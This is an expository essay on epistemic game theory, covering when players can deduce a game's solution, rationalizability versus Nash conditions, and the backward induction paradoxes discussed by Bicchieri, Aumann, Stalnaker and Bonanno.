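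- Rationality: all of a player's plausible actions are best replies to one and the same belief about the opponent.
- Inheritance: plausible actions remain plausible after implausible ones have been removed.

In matching pennies, suppose heads were Ann's only plausible action. Removing tails from her options should leave Bob's plausible actions plausible. But Bob's only best reply is now tails, so tails must be his only plausible action. Removing heads from his options should then leave heads plausible for Ann, yet her best reply to tails is tails. Similar arguments rule out tails as Ann's only plausible action and either side as Bob's, so both sides must be plausible for both players. Brandl and Brandt prove that in almost all two-player zero-sum games, the two conditions pick out exactly the actions that the players use with positive probability in the game's only equilibrium.

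This avoids the problem of why anyone should toss a coin, because the conditions don't specify how often a player should take each plausible action. Ann may show heads every time if she thinks Bob favours heads. On Brandl and Brandt's interpretation, the players must still both understand that judgements of plausibility persist when implausible actions disappear, which is a weaker form of publicity than knowing a complete theory.

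Outside zero-sum games, several rules may satisfy the conditions, or none may. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. Three rules satisfy the conditions here. One makes only the first option plausible, another only the second, and the third both. Brandl and Brandt regard the choice among equilibria as a matter of convention. They also construct a game with a single equilibrium in which no rule satisfies both conditions, because consistency with different smaller games would require incompatible judgements about which actions are plausible.

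## When players can deduce the solution of a game

A convention can settle which equilibrium people play, but they cannot work it out from a table of payoffs. Nash wanted the players to be able to deduce the solution for themselves. Deducibility, the fourth reading of the requirement, makes this a condition on solutions. One can argue for it like this:

1. People who play a game once, without talking first, have nothing to go on except the description of the game and their knowledge that they are all rational.
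2. If the game has a solution, each of them can know what it is.
3. They can know this only by deriving it from what they have to go on.
4. So the solution follows from the description of the game and assumptions about rationality.

Premise 1 leaves out customs, habits and anything else that real players bring with them. Premise 2 could mean that each player can know her own part of the solution, or that she can know everyone's part.

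### Games as postulates

Artemov treats a game as a list of postulates, much as a geometer starts from axioms. For an ordinary game, the list contains the following:

- Each player chooses exactly one strategy and knows which one.
- Each player ranks the possible outcomes in a given order.
- The players arrive at a profile only if it is common knowledge there that they are all rational.
- All of this is common knowledge.

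The rankings do not show how much better one outcome is than another, so expected utilities have no meaning here, and Artemov considers only pure strategies. He also uses Robert Aumann's very weak definition of rationality, under which a player is irrational only if some other strategy would do better against every combination of choices that she thinks the others might make.

Most theorists describe what players know with a model, which lists possible situations and records what each player does and knows in each. Artemov objects that a claim can be true in one model without following from the rules of the game, and that the players would need common knowledge of the model as well as of the rules. It is hard to imagine anyone announcing a model to a group the way they could announce the rules in plain English.

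### War and Peace

In Artemov's main example, a big country and a small one each choose between war and peace. The big country's payoff comes first.

| | Small country: war | Small country: peace |
|---|---|---|
| Big country: war | 2, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Big country: peace | 0, 1 | 3, 3 |

The small country does better with peace whatever the big one does, since it gets 2 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 1. The big country does best by matching the small one's choice. If their rationality is common knowledge, the big country can work out that its neighbour will choose peace, so it chooses peace too. Both countries can follow this reasoning, so both know that the result will be peace, which makes mutual peace a definitive solution.

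Suppose that both countries know the payoffs and both are rational, but neither knows that the other is. Suppose also that a country with several rational strategies chooses the one with the best worst case. The small country still chooses peace. The big country cannot rule out an attack, so both its strategies are rational. It chooses war, which brings it at least 1, because peace might bring it 0. The postulates therefore imply that the big country chooses war and the small one chooses peace, which makes this the game's only solution. But this solution is not definitive, because the big country does not know that the small one will choose peace. If it knew, it would choose peace too and get 3 instead of 1.

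The big country can still know that war is the sound choice by the standard it follows, because it knows the payoffs, knows that it can't rule out an attack, and can easily compare the worst cases. Its choice is also stable, since it learns nothing about its neighbour's plans from knowing that it will go to war itself. But the solution fails the test of publicity. If the big country knew the theory and expected its neighbour to follow the theory too, it would have a reason to choose peace.

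So premise 2 is true in this game if it concerns only the player's own part, and false if it concerns the whole profile. The argument supports definitive solutions only on the second interpretation, which is harder to defend. A country that must choose without knowing its neighbour's plans is much like someone deciding whether to take an umbrella without knowing the weather. Nobody thinks that person must be able to predict the weather to choose soundly.

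### What follows from the postulates

Artemov proves that every definitive solution is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a profile is a definitive solution, so each player knows what the others will choose. If it were not an equilibrium, some player would have a strategy that does better against those choices, and she would know this because she knows the choices and the payoffs. By Aumann's definition she would then be irrational, which contradicts the assumption that the players are rational.

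The proof does not require anyone to know that the others are rational. It also works for any stricter definition of rationality. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so if the players can use only pure strategies, no definition of rationality at least as strict as Aumann's can give them a definitive solution.

But on Aumann's definition, a game with two or more equilibria never has a definitive solution. Suppose, for example, that the two hunters both hunt the deer and this is common knowledge. Each is doing the best she can, so all the postulates are true. They are also true if both hunt hares and this is common knowledge. Since the postulates are compatible with either result, they can't imply either one.

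A game has a definitive solution if and only if exactly one strategy profile survives iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. One strategy strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other players do. The theorist deletes every strictly dominated strategy, then any that have become strictly dominated in the smaller game, and repeats this until there are none left to delete. In War and Peace, the theorist deletes the small country's war strategy first and then the big country's, which leaves mutual peace.

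The procedure sometimes deletes nothing even though the game has only one equilibrium. This happens in another of Artemov's examples, whose players I'll call Ann and Bob.

| | Bob: left | Bob: middle | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: up | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Ann: down | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibrium in pure strategies is for Ann to go up and Bob to go left. Ann does better going up if Bob goes left or middle, and going down if he goes right. Going right is never Bob's best reply, but neither of his other strategies beats it in both rows, so it counts as rational. As long as Bob may go right, Ann may go down, and then Bob may go middle.

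Ann could deduce more if she knew Bob's utilities as well as his ranking. If Bob's credence that she will go up is p, he values left at 2p, middle at 2(1 − p) and right at 1. Right is among his best options only when p is exactly 0.5, where all three tie. If right were worth 0.9 to him instead, his ranking would be the same but he would never choose it. Ann could then rule it out and go up, and Bob could foresee this and go left.

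Artemov reports that 75 per cent of games with two players and two strategies each have a definitive solution, leaving aside games with ties. If the rankings are random, each player has a dominant strategy half the time. A game has a definitive solution if at least one player has a dominant strategy, because the other can predict that choice and pick the best reply. In the remaining quarter of games neither player has one, and half of these games have two equilibria while half have none. As games get larger, the share with a definitive solution falls towards zero.

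With stronger assumptions about rationality, players can deduce more. Artemov shows that for any equilibrium, some definition of rationality makes it the definitive solution. The definition stipulates that the players are rational at that profile and nowhere else. If this is common knowledge, they can rule out every other profile. Artemov doesn't propose this as a serious account of rationality. It works much like the trusted friend's announcement that Ann and Bob would both choose the first option, except that the announcement is now part of the definition. Deducibility is therefore a real constraint only if we limit what counts as an assumption about rationality.

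### Johansen's postulates

The economist Leif Johansen proposed a less arbitrary set of assumptions in 1982, for games with a single equilibrium:

1. A player decides only on the basis of the strategies open to both players and their payoffs.
2. She assumes that the other player is rational in the same way as she is.
3. If a decision is rational for one player, the other can correctly predict it.
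4. Being able to predict the other's actions, she maximises her own payoff against them.

The first postulate is close to premise 1 of the argument for deducibility. The third is itself a knowability requirement, since under it a choice is rational for a player only if the other player can foresee it. We can therefore use Johansen's postulates to explain how equilibrium follows from such a requirement, but using them to defend the requirement would beg the question.

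Hu and Kaneko (2014), in *Undecidability arising from Prediction/Decision Making in an Interdependent Situation*, build a formal logic around similar assumptions. In their theory, Ann must choose a best reply to every decision she thinks Bob may make, she must think that he has at least one possible decision, and he must be able to predict hers. She believes that he reasons in the same way, that he believes the same about her, and so on without end. Her beliefs about the payoffs are nested in the same way. Hu and Kaneko ask, for each of her strategies, whether she can derive from these beliefs that it is a possible decision for her.

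The answer depends on whether the equilibria are what Nash called interchangeable, meaning that combining Ann's part of one equilibrium with Bob's part of another always gives an equilibrium. Suppose two hunters are already going after the deer together, and each only has to choose between two equally good spears. Every pair of spears is an equilibrium, so the equilibria are interchangeable.

Hu and Kaneko prove that in such games, if a strategy belongs to an equilibrium, Ann can derive that it is a possible decision, and if it doesn't, she can derive that it isn't. Each hunter can therefore know that bringing either spear is a possible decision. On Artemov's approach, their game has no definitive solution, because neither hunter can deduce which spear the other will bring. Hu and Kaneko's result fits the view that a solution may contain several options, as it does for a voter who values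 two candidates equally.

### Options that a player can neither accept nor reject

Now let Ann and Bob play the earlier game in which matching on the first option pays more than matching on the second.

| | Bob: first | Bob: second |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: first | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: second | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The equilibria are not interchangeable, because both players get nothing if Ann takes her part from one and Bob takes his from the other. Hu and Kaneko prove that Ann can derive neither that her first option is a possible decision nor that it isn't. The same is true of her second option and of both of Bob's.

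The proof resembles Artemov's argument about games with several equilibria. Hu and Kaneko describe two situations in which everything Ann believes is true. Only the first options are possible decisions in one situation, and only the second options are in the other, so her beliefs can't imply either answer. The result would be the same if the first equilibrium paid each player 100.

A player may be able to deduce whether some options are possible decisions but not others. Hu and Kaneko (2012), in *Critical Comparisons between the Nash Noncooperative Theory and Rationalizability*, discuss a game in which both players get 1 unless both choose their second option, in which case both get 0. Every other pair of choices is an equilibrium, and these equilibria form two overlapping interchangeable sets. In one set, Ann chooses her first option and Bob may choose either of his. In the other, Bob chooses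 his first option and Ann may choose either of hers. Since Ann's first option is in both sets, the 2014 theorem implies that she can derive that it is a possible decision. Her second option is in only one set, so she can derive neither that it is a possible decision nor that it is not, but she can still choose soundly by taking her first option.

In matching pennies without mixed strategies, Ann can derive from the theory that neither side of the coin is a possible decision, so she knows that she needs another way to choose. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, she can't derive such a conclusion, and Hu and Kaneko point out that she may not even notice that her beliefs don't settle which decisions are possible.

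Hu and Kaneko compare their result to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent and suitably precise theory of arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. The players' beliefs about each other's beliefs refer back to themselves, but Hu and Kaneko say that this isn't enough to produce the result. The payoffs must also make one player's right choice depend on which equilibrium the other has in mind.

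They also describe an earlier result by Kaneko and Takashi Nagashima about a three-player game whose only equilibrium uses mixed strategies with probabilities involving irrational numbers such as √51. The players have common knowledge that an equilibrium exists, but their language has no names for these numbers, so they can't prove that any particular profile is the equilibrium. Adding the missing names to the language solves the problem, but this wouldn't help in Ann and Bob's game, where every strategy already has a name.

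### All predictions or some

Ann should follow the obvious advice to choose the first option if her credence p that Bob will choose it is above 1/3, because 2p is then more than 1 − p. But it is unclear where she would get this credence, because if Bob reasons in the same way, he should choose the first option only if he is confident enough that she will.

Hu and Kaneko (2026), in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, compare two ways of handling this uncertainty. Let E₁ be the set of Ann's possible decisions and E₂ the set of Bob's. In what they call the Nash theory,

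every strategy in E₁ is a best reply to **every** strategy in E₂, and vice versa.

Rationalizability, the theory of Bernheim and Pearce, requires less:

every strategy in E₁ is a best reply to **some** strategy in E₂, and vice versa.

In each case the solution consists of the largest sets that meet the condition. In Ann and Bob's game, the Nash condition holds if both sets contain only the first option, and also if both contain only the second. It fails if both sets contain both options, because the first option is not a best reply to the second. So two pairs of sets meet the condition, and neither is the largest. Rationalizability allows each player both options, because each option is a best reply if the other player chooses the same one.

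To find the rationalizable strategies, one starts with all strategies and repeatedly removes any that is not a best reply to something the other player might still do, until there are none left to remove. Hu and Kaneko say that this is equivalent to deleting dominated strategies. That is true if the players' beliefs can be probabilities and mixed strategies can dominate, but not for the pure-strategy version they define. In the game with left, middle and right, this version first removes Bob's right, because it is never a best reply to a definite prediction, then Ann's down and then Bob's middle, leaving only the equilibrium. Artemov's procedure deletes nothing in that game.

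Rationalizability can also leave everything in place when there is only one equilibrium, as in this game from the 2012 paper:

| | Bob: first | Bob: second | Bob: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: first | 5, 5 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Ann: second | ½, ½ | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Ann: third | ½, ½ | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The only equilibrium, even with mixed strategies, is for both players to choose their first options. But Ann's second option is best for her if Bob chooses his second, his second is best for him if she chooses her third, her third is best if he chooses his third, and his third is best if she chooses her second. Every option is therefore rationalizable. Both players can deduce that the Nash theory's solution is for them to choose their first options.

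Hu and Kaneko think that only the Nash theory treats the other player as an independent decision-maker. If Bob may choose any of several actions, Ann should be ready for all of them. They say that under rationalizability she can justify whatever she likes by picking a convenient prediction. In 2012 they compared her to the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If some factor instead determines her prediction, it must be something other than the payoffs, and Johansen's first postulate excludes such factors. They regard this as a deterministic view that conflicts with the players' free will.

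A defender of rationalizability can answer that "some" describes what the theorist knows, not how Ann reasons. Ann chooses what is best given the credences she has. The theorist doesn't know her credences, so he lists the strategies that some reasonable belief would support. Hu and Kaneko themselves quote a textbook by Andreu Mas-Colell and colleagues that defines the rationalizable strategies as those that "may be played" when the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge. This definition predicts only what could happen. It doesn't recommend a strategy to Ann or permit her to believe whatever is convenient.

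The defender can also say that the Nash condition is too strict for someone who is uncertain. Nobody has to show that an umbrella is best in every kind of weather to justify taking one. If Ann's credence that Bob will choose first is 0.9, choosing first is worth 1.8 to her and choosing second is worth 0.1, so she has an excellent reason to choose first even though Bob may choose second. The defender can add that respecting Bob's independence might equally mean admitting that she cannot deduce what he will do. Hu and Kaneko can still ask where the 0.9 came from. If it came from experience or custom, the defender has to reject premise 1 of the argument for deducibility, at least for Ann.

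In Hu and Kaneko's view, undecidability marks the point at which players need something beyond knowledge of the payoffs and good reasoning, such as social norms. They do not count it as a failure of the Nash theory. Players might follow a principle of preferring an equilibrium that is better for both of them, which would select the first options in Ann and Bob's game. Past experience might also make one equilibrium stand out. In the 2012 game where both get 1 unless both choose second, a principle of symmetry would be enough, since only one equilibrium has both players doing the same thing.

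This is a reasonable defence of a theory about the limits of deduction, and it is compatible with the knowability requirement. But the theory gives Ann no advice in a game where most people would find the choice easy. Rationalizability doesn't have this gap, because, as Hu and Kaneko note in 2014, players with suitable beliefs about the payoffs can always work out which of their strategies are rationalizable. So although the requirement has mostly been used to argue for equilibrium, rationalizability satisfies it in more games, but in many of them, including this one, it permits every strategy.

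### Knowing how the other player decides

A player may correctly predict another player's choice without understanding how that player made it. Zambrano (2004), in *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology*, studies players who have beliefs about each other's decision rules. A decision rule specifies what a player would do for each set of beliefs she might have, and it is rational if it always gives a best reply to those beliefs.

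Zambrano uses Cournot's theory of competition to introduce the problem. The owners of the two mineral springs face a price of 8 minus the total quantity sold. Suppose each owner thinks the other will sell a fixed quantity, whatever the other believes. An owner who expects the other to sell x will sell (8 − x)/2, so what she sells depends on her beliefs, and each is wrong about the other's rule. Suppose she realises this and expects him to sell (8 − y)/2, where y is what he expects her to sell. Her best reply is then 2 + y/4, which depends on what she thinks he believes. If he reasons the same way, each is again using a more complicated rule than the other has considered.

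The players can still reach the equilibrium. If each is certain that the other will sell 8/3, both sell 8/3. But each thinks the other would have sold that amount whatever he expected. Zambrano says that in such cases the players are in equilibrium "by accident".

The general result concerns games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. In such games, three conditions cannot all hold:

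- Whatever rules the players use, each could in principle anticipate at least some of the other's choices with high confidence.
- The rules that the players consider possible are diverse, so that if they include a rule for one player, they also include simple variations on it for the other.
- These rules include a rational one for each player.

To prove this, Zambrano takes any rule for Ann and constructs an "evil twin" for Bob, a rule that pairs each of her choices with the action that gives her most reason to regret it. In matching pennies, if Ann's rule has her show heads, the twin shows tails. The second condition ensures that the twin is among the rules under consideration. The first condition implies that Ann would confidently expect the twin's action if she held some set of beliefs. But her rule would then have her show heads while expecting tails, so it is not rational. The same reasoning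 applies to every rule she might have, so none of the rules under consideration is rational.

So if the players use rational rules and the first two conditions hold, each is using a rule that the other has not considered. If they are also certain that the first two conditions hold, each is wrongly certain that the other's rule is irrational. This does not contradict Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem, because players can know each other's conjectures, and know that each chooses rationally given his actual beliefs, without knowing what the other would have done with different beliefs. *Rationality, strategic uncertainty, and belief diversity in non-cooperative games* (Zambrano 2018) gives a related version in which the players cannot leave open all three of these possibilities: that the opponent uses a rational strategy to reach his choice, that they can come to know what everyone will do,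 and that they are uncertain about it.

Zambrano considers the diversity condition natural because a cautious player would not dismiss simple variations on rules she takes seriously. But the condition also makes her take seriously opponents who would hurt themselves to spoil her choice. A player who knows that her opponent is rational has good reason to dismiss that possibility, and she may then be able to deduce a great deal. A spring owner who can earn anything at all never does best by selling more than 4. If each owner knows this about the other, neither sells less than 2, because (8 − 4)/2 = 2. If they know that too, neither sells more than 3. Repeating the reasoning raises the lower limit to 2.5, and the two limits converge on 8/3. The owners can deduce the equilibrium from common knowledge of rationality, provided that they don't keep an open mind about how the other might decide.

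## Backward induction and theories that contradict themselves when known

The spring owners could deduce their equilibrium by ruling out what a rational opponent would never do. When players move in turn, a similar method, backward induction, solves many games. But it depends on what a player would do at points in the game that rational players never reach. A player who did reach one would have just seen the other player make a move that the theory rules out. Several theorists have concluded that the theory contradicts itself once the players know it.

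### Three moves

Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue, and each sees every move the other makes. The first number in each pair is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| Who moves | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 0 | Bob moves |
| Bob | 0, 2 | Ann moves again |
| Ann | 3, 1 | 2, 4 |

Backward induction starts from the last move, where Ann gets 3 by stopping and 2 by continuing, so she would stop. Bob therefore gets 2 by stopping and 1 by continuing, so he would stop too. At the start, then, Ann gets 1 by stopping and 0 by continuing, so she stops. Both players would have done better if the game had gone on to the last move, whatever Ann then did. Theorists call longer games of this kind centipede games.

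Backward induction gives a single answer as long as no player is indifferent between two results. Ties can produce several answers. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) illustrates this with the Ultimatum game. Ann proposes a division of some good in whole percentages, and neither player gets anything if Bob rejects it. If Ann proposes to keep everything, Bob gets nothing whether he accepts or rejects. She should therefore keep everything if he would accept that division, and leave him 1 per cent if he would reject it.

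Theorists adopted backward induction because Nash equilibrium allows empty threats. Bonanno (1991), in *The Logic of Rational Play in Games of Perfect Information*, gives a game in which Ann can stop for (0, 2) or hand the move to Bob, who then chooses between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose Bob plans to choose (−1, −1). Ann then does best to stop, and as long as she stops, Bob's plan does not lower his payoff, so the two plans form an equilibrium. But a rational Bob would not carry out the threat. To exclude such cases, theorists require a solution to prescribe a rational choice at every point, including points the players never reach if they follow the solution.

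### What Bob would think

In the three-move game, the advice to Ann depends on what Bob would do if she continued. If the players know the theory and know that Ann is rational, Bob doesn't expect her to continue, so he would need an explanation if she did.

Bob might decide that Ann is irrational. Let q be his credence that she will also continue at the last move. Continuing is then worth (1 − q) × 1 + q × 4 = 1 + 3q to him, and stopping is worth 2, so he should continue if q is above 1/3. If he does, Ann can get 3 by stopping at the last move. Continuing at her first move is therefore clever if it makes her look irrational enough. But if Bob realises this, he shouldn't treat it as a sign of irrationality, and he should expect her to stop at the last move. He should then stop at his own move, in which case continuing wasn't clever for Ann.

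Reinhard Selten suggested treating surprising moves as slips. On this view, Ann meant to stop and pressed the wrong button. Since she is unlikely to slip twice, Bob still expects her to stop at the last move, and the backward induction argument holds. This works well enough for a single surprise, but a player who has continued forty times in a long centipede game would have had to slip forty times, and Bob would be foolish to expect her to stop next time. Bonanno adds that Selten himself accepted that absolutely rational players make no mistakes.

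Bob could also doubt that he has the right description of the game. In Bonanno's example, one player enters a room where there is supposed to be a $100 bill on the table, and comes out without it. A second player can then go in and take the bill. She is strongly convinced that the first player is rational, so she concludes that there was no bill, or that it was counterfeit, and stays outside. It would be odd to call her irrational, yet backward induction requires her to go in, because it holds the description of the game fixed whatever happens.

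### Too much knowledge

In *Self-refuting theories of strategic interaction*, Bicchieri (1989) derives a contradiction from the assumptions that the players in certain games with successive moves are rational and have common knowledge of the theory of the game. She also holds that backward induction requires much less knowledge, and that the contradiction doesn't arise if the players know only what backward induction requires.

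The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* presents a later version of her result. The players follow backward induction if each of them, at each of her moves, is rational, knows the game, and knows what the next player to move will know. In the three-move game this comes to the following:

- At the last move, Ann is rational and knows the payoffs.
- At his move, Bob is rational, knows the payoffs, and knows that Ann is rational and knows them.
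- At the start, Ann is rational, knows the payoffs, and knows everything just listed about Bob.

If Bob knows no more than this and Ann continues, he can explain her move by supposing that she didn't know he was rational, or didn't know that he knew she was rational. Either way, he still expects her to prefer 3 to 2 at the last move, so he stops. Ann can predict this, so she stops at the start.

If Bob also knows that Ann knows these things about him, he can follow her reasoning and conclude that she will stop at the start. If she continued, he would know that she had, but he would also know facts that imply she hadn't. Common knowledge gives Bob this extra knowledge and much more. So the theory's advice to Ann depends on how Bob would respond if she continued, but what the players know about the theory rules out any situation in which he responds.

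Bicchieri (1988), in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge*, states the result for games of any finite length. The number of levels of knowledge must be finite and proportional to the length of the game, and any higher number leads to inconsistency. A longer game needs more levels because the reasoning has more steps. But it is strange that players who can solve a game should lose that ability by learning more about each other.

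Philip Reny similarly argued in *Common Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information* (1988) that rationality cannot remain common knowledge throughout a large class of games with successive moves. According to Bonanno, Reny also showed that two players can have common belief in rationality at every point of a game if and only if backward induction play reaches every point. The three-move game fails this condition because backward induction play reaches only one of its points.

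Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden discussed players who repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times. By backward induction, each player should defect in the last round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first. But if one player cooperated in the first round, the other might stop believing that she was rational. So neither can assume that the other would keep defecting whatever happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Pettit and Sugden's argument concerns common belief, which, unlike common knowledge, can turn out to be false.

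Common knowledge of the theory is still consistent at the start of the three-move game, because it is possible that Ann stops and everybody knew that she would. The contradiction appears only when we add that she continues, and any correct prediction contradicts the claim that something else happens. Bicchieri's argument therefore also needs the premise that the theory must remain consistent when we add moves that it rules out. The reason for accepting this premise is that Ann is supposed to choose by comparing stopping with continuing, and she can't do this unless the theory has coherent implications about what would happen if she continued.

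*Inconsistencies in extensive games* accepts that there is a problem but denies that common knowledge causes it. It derives another contradiction from the minimal beliefs that Bicchieri considers safe, and concludes that a description of the players' beliefs must include how they would revise them. On this view, assuming fewer levels of knowledge doesn't solve the problem, because the theory still doesn't specify what Bob should believe after a surprise. The paper also rejects Bicchieri's suggestion that these inconsistencies make it plausible for players to depart from equilibrium.

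### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann came to the opposite conclusion in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that in games of perfect information, where every player sees all the earlier moves, common knowledge of rationality implies the backward induction outcome.

The proof uses the weak definition of rationality that Artemov borrowed from Aumann, but applies it separately at each point where a player might have to move, counting only the payoff her plan would give her from that point on. To be rational overall, she must be rational at every such point, including any she knows the game will never reach.

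In the three-move game, Ann knows that stopping at the last move gives her 3 and continuing gives her 2, so a rational plan for her includes stopping there. Bob knows that she is rational, so he knows she plans to stop there, and he must plan to stop at his own move. Ann knows this, so she must plan to stop at the start. Bob's plan only has to make sense given what he knows before the game begins, so the proof doesn't depend on what he would believe if he saw Ann continue.

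Aumann and Reny can therefore both be right. Aumann's theorem assumes that the players have common knowledge of rationality when the game starts, and Reny argues that they could not all keep it if somebody made a move that the theory excludes. They disagree about whether Bob's plan has to make sense given what he would believe at the time.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Aumann on the grounds that knowledge implies truth, so evidence could not overturn common knowledge of Ann's rationality. This shows that if Bob knows Ann is rational, he will never discover that she is irrational, but it doesn't show that he would still have known she was rational if she had continued. Similarly, a man may know that his front door is locked, but he would not have known this if he had come home and found it open.

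Binmore argues in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge* that rational players would not necessarily keep to backward induction after someone had departed from it, and he believes most theorists now accept this. Robert Stalnaker went further and proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply the backward induction solution. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traces the conflict between Aumann and Stalnaker to how they read the conditional "if the player were to reach this point, she would be rational there." Aumann judges Bob's plan by what Bob actually knows, while Stalnaker judges it by what Bob would believe in the most similar situation in which Ann had continued, where he might no longer trust her to stop. Halpern constructs a model in which both results are true.

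In a later note, Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, accepts that the 1995 theorem depends on conditionals of this kind and proves a result for the centipede game that requires less. It is enough that, at the start, the players have common knowledge that they will choose rationally at the points the game actually gets to. In the three-move game, one can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the game gets to the last move. Ann takes 3, and Bob gets 1.
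2. Bob knew that she would do this, so he knowingly gave up 2 for 1, which is irrational. So the game does not get to the last move.
3. If Ann continues at the start, Bob therefore stops, and she gets 0.
4. Ann knows this, so she would knowingly be giving up 1 for 0. So she stops at the start.

This justifies predicting that Ann will stop, but Bob can't use it to decide what to do if she doesn't. The result is therefore compatible with the view that the description of the game doesn't settle what he would do.

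Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, find that each player must know that the others are rational at later points, but need not know that they were rational at earlier ones. This seems to let Bob think that Ann's first move was foolish and still trust her next one. But their theorem treats a player who moves twice as two separate players, so the first Ann's blunder need not be evidence about the second. In the actual game they are the same person, and people who do foolish things once are more likely to do them again.

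### How a good option can rule itself out

Bonanno approaches the subject without mentioning knowledge at all. A solution, on his definition, is anything that follows by ordinary logic from the description of the game and the statement that every player is rational. This is deducibility in a very pure form. To make use of it, he needs a rule that connects being rational with taking particular actions, and he begins with a natural one:

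A rational player does not take an action that brings her at most a if another action brings her at least b, where a is less than b.

This leads to a contradiction even when there is only one player, although it sounds obvious. In Bonanno's example, a decider has three options, red, green and blue, which pay 1, 0 and 2 respectively.

1. Red pays 1, green pays 0 and blue pays 2, and she takes exactly one of them.
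2. By the rule, if she is rational, she takes neither red nor green. So if she is rational, she takes blue.
3. So if she is rational, she does not take green.
4. In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Since she does not take green, it is true that if she takes green, she gets 15.
5. Blue pays 2, which is less than 15. By the rule, if she is rational, she does not take blue.

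Steps 2 and 5 imply that if she is rational, she both takes blue and does not take it. So she is not rational, whatever she does. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the assumption that she is rational implies every possible choice, and all three options count as solutions.

The number 15 has no special significance. If the theory implies that a rational player takes a certain option, it also implies that she doesn't take the others. The conditional "if she takes it, she gets more than the largest payoff in the game" is then true of each option she doesn't take. Bonanno proves that the rule fails in this way for every game that has a solution. The five-and-ten problem, in which a computer program reasons about its own choice by proving theorems, involves the same kind of conditional.

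Hardly anyone would make this mistake about buttons on a table. A person who has decided against green knows that it would have paid her 0, because she reads the conditional as a claim about what would happen if she took green. The logic in Bonanno's example has no such conditional, only a statement that is automatically true when she takes something else.

*Analogues of the Liar Paradox in Systems of Epistemic Logic* (1987) makes the broader claim that some very plausible principles of rationality on which game theorists rely are inconsistent as usually stated. It compares them to the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is not true", and builds versions of the paradox with "provable", "self-evident" and "justifiable" in place of "true". Bonanno's example is also circular, because whether an option counts as rational depends on what follows from assuming that the decider chooses rationally,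 but it contains no self-referential sentence.

### Bonanno's repair

Bonanno removes the circle by limiting the premises we may use. When we compare a player's actions, we may use the description of the game, the fact that she must choose among those actions, and the assumption that the other players are rational. We may not use the assumption that she is rational at any step.

The weakened rule still excludes red and green, because the payoffs are part of the description. But the claim that green would bring 15 came from the assumption that she is rational, so we can't use it to exclude blue, and blue remains.

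The restriction also forbids some harmless reasoning. Suppose she first decides whether to take red, and chooses between green and blue only if she declines it. By backward induction, she would take blue at the second step, so declining red is worth 2 and she should decline it. This argument evaluates the first step by assuming she will be rational at the second, which the restriction forbids. Bonanno gets the same answer another way. The description implies that she will end up with exactly one of the three, so we can treat the two steps as a single choice among payoffs of 1, 0 and 2. He proves that this works for every one-person game with a finite number of moves, a single best payoff and no element of chance.

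With several players, and again leaving aside chance and ties, the weakened rule lets us use backward induction to solve any game of perfect information in which nobody moves more than once along any path. For example, if the three-move game ended with (3, 1) as soon as Bob continued, Ann would have only one move. We could use Bob's rationality to show that he would stop, and then use that to show that a rational Ann would stop at the first move.

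In the full game, the argument breaks down at its last step, which concerns Ann's first move. We can show that a rational Ann would stop at the last move, and that if both players are rational and Bob gets to move, he stops. But the conclusion about Bob depends on Ann's rationality, so we can't use it to evaluate her first move. Bonanno thinks there is a good reason for this restriction, because we would otherwise be supposing that Ann is rational and gets to move a second time in order to prove that if she is rational she never does. Balkenborg and Winter avoid the difficulty by treating Ann as two players, but Bonanno says that this solves the problem only by ignoring it.

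The weakened rule still lets us solve some games in which someone moves twice. If stopping at once paid Ann 4, more than she could get any other way, it would follow directly from the rule that she should stop. But we can't use the rule to show that rational players defect throughout a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Bonanno's theory also allows solutions that are not Nash equilibria. Suppose Ann can stop for (0, 2) or let Bob choose between (−1, 1) and (2, −1). She stops, because Bob would choose (−1, 1). Since Bob never moves, "if Bob moves, he chooses (2, −1)" is true for the same reason that green was said to pay 15. So a plan in which he chooses (2, −1) is part of a solution, even though Ann would do better to let him choose if he really had that plan. Bonanno proves that all the solutions of a game lead to the same actual moves, provided that the assumptions are consistent, so this doesn't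 affect the prediction. But his theory gives no way to distinguish good advice from bad for moves that don't occur.

He leaves open whether a stronger rule could solve more games without reintroducing the contradiction. He concludes that if no such rule exists, game theorists do need conditionals about what would happen, because without them only a small class of games has a satisfactory solution.

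### Where the fault lies

Common knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because a similar puzzle arises with a single person. Bonanno borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A vegetarian can join an expedition to the North Pole where the only food will be canned meat. He considers eating meat the second worst thing that could happen to him, after dying. If he is rational, he stays at home. We then learn that he has joined, and someone asks whether he will eat the meat. The obvious reply is that something in the story must be wrong, and we can't tell what he will do until we know what it is.

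Bonanno's contradiction does not count against knowability either. After the repair, the decider can still know that blue is sound and that she will take it. The repair only prevents her from using that knowledge to work out what green would bring. Reading the conditionals as claims about what would happen has the same effect, since green would pay 0 whether or not she takes it. Accessibility and stability are therefore safe in this example. The argument for deducibility needs more care. A player who is allowed to derive her choice from any truth about the game, including her own rationality, can derive a contradiction if she also uses the wrong kind of conditional.

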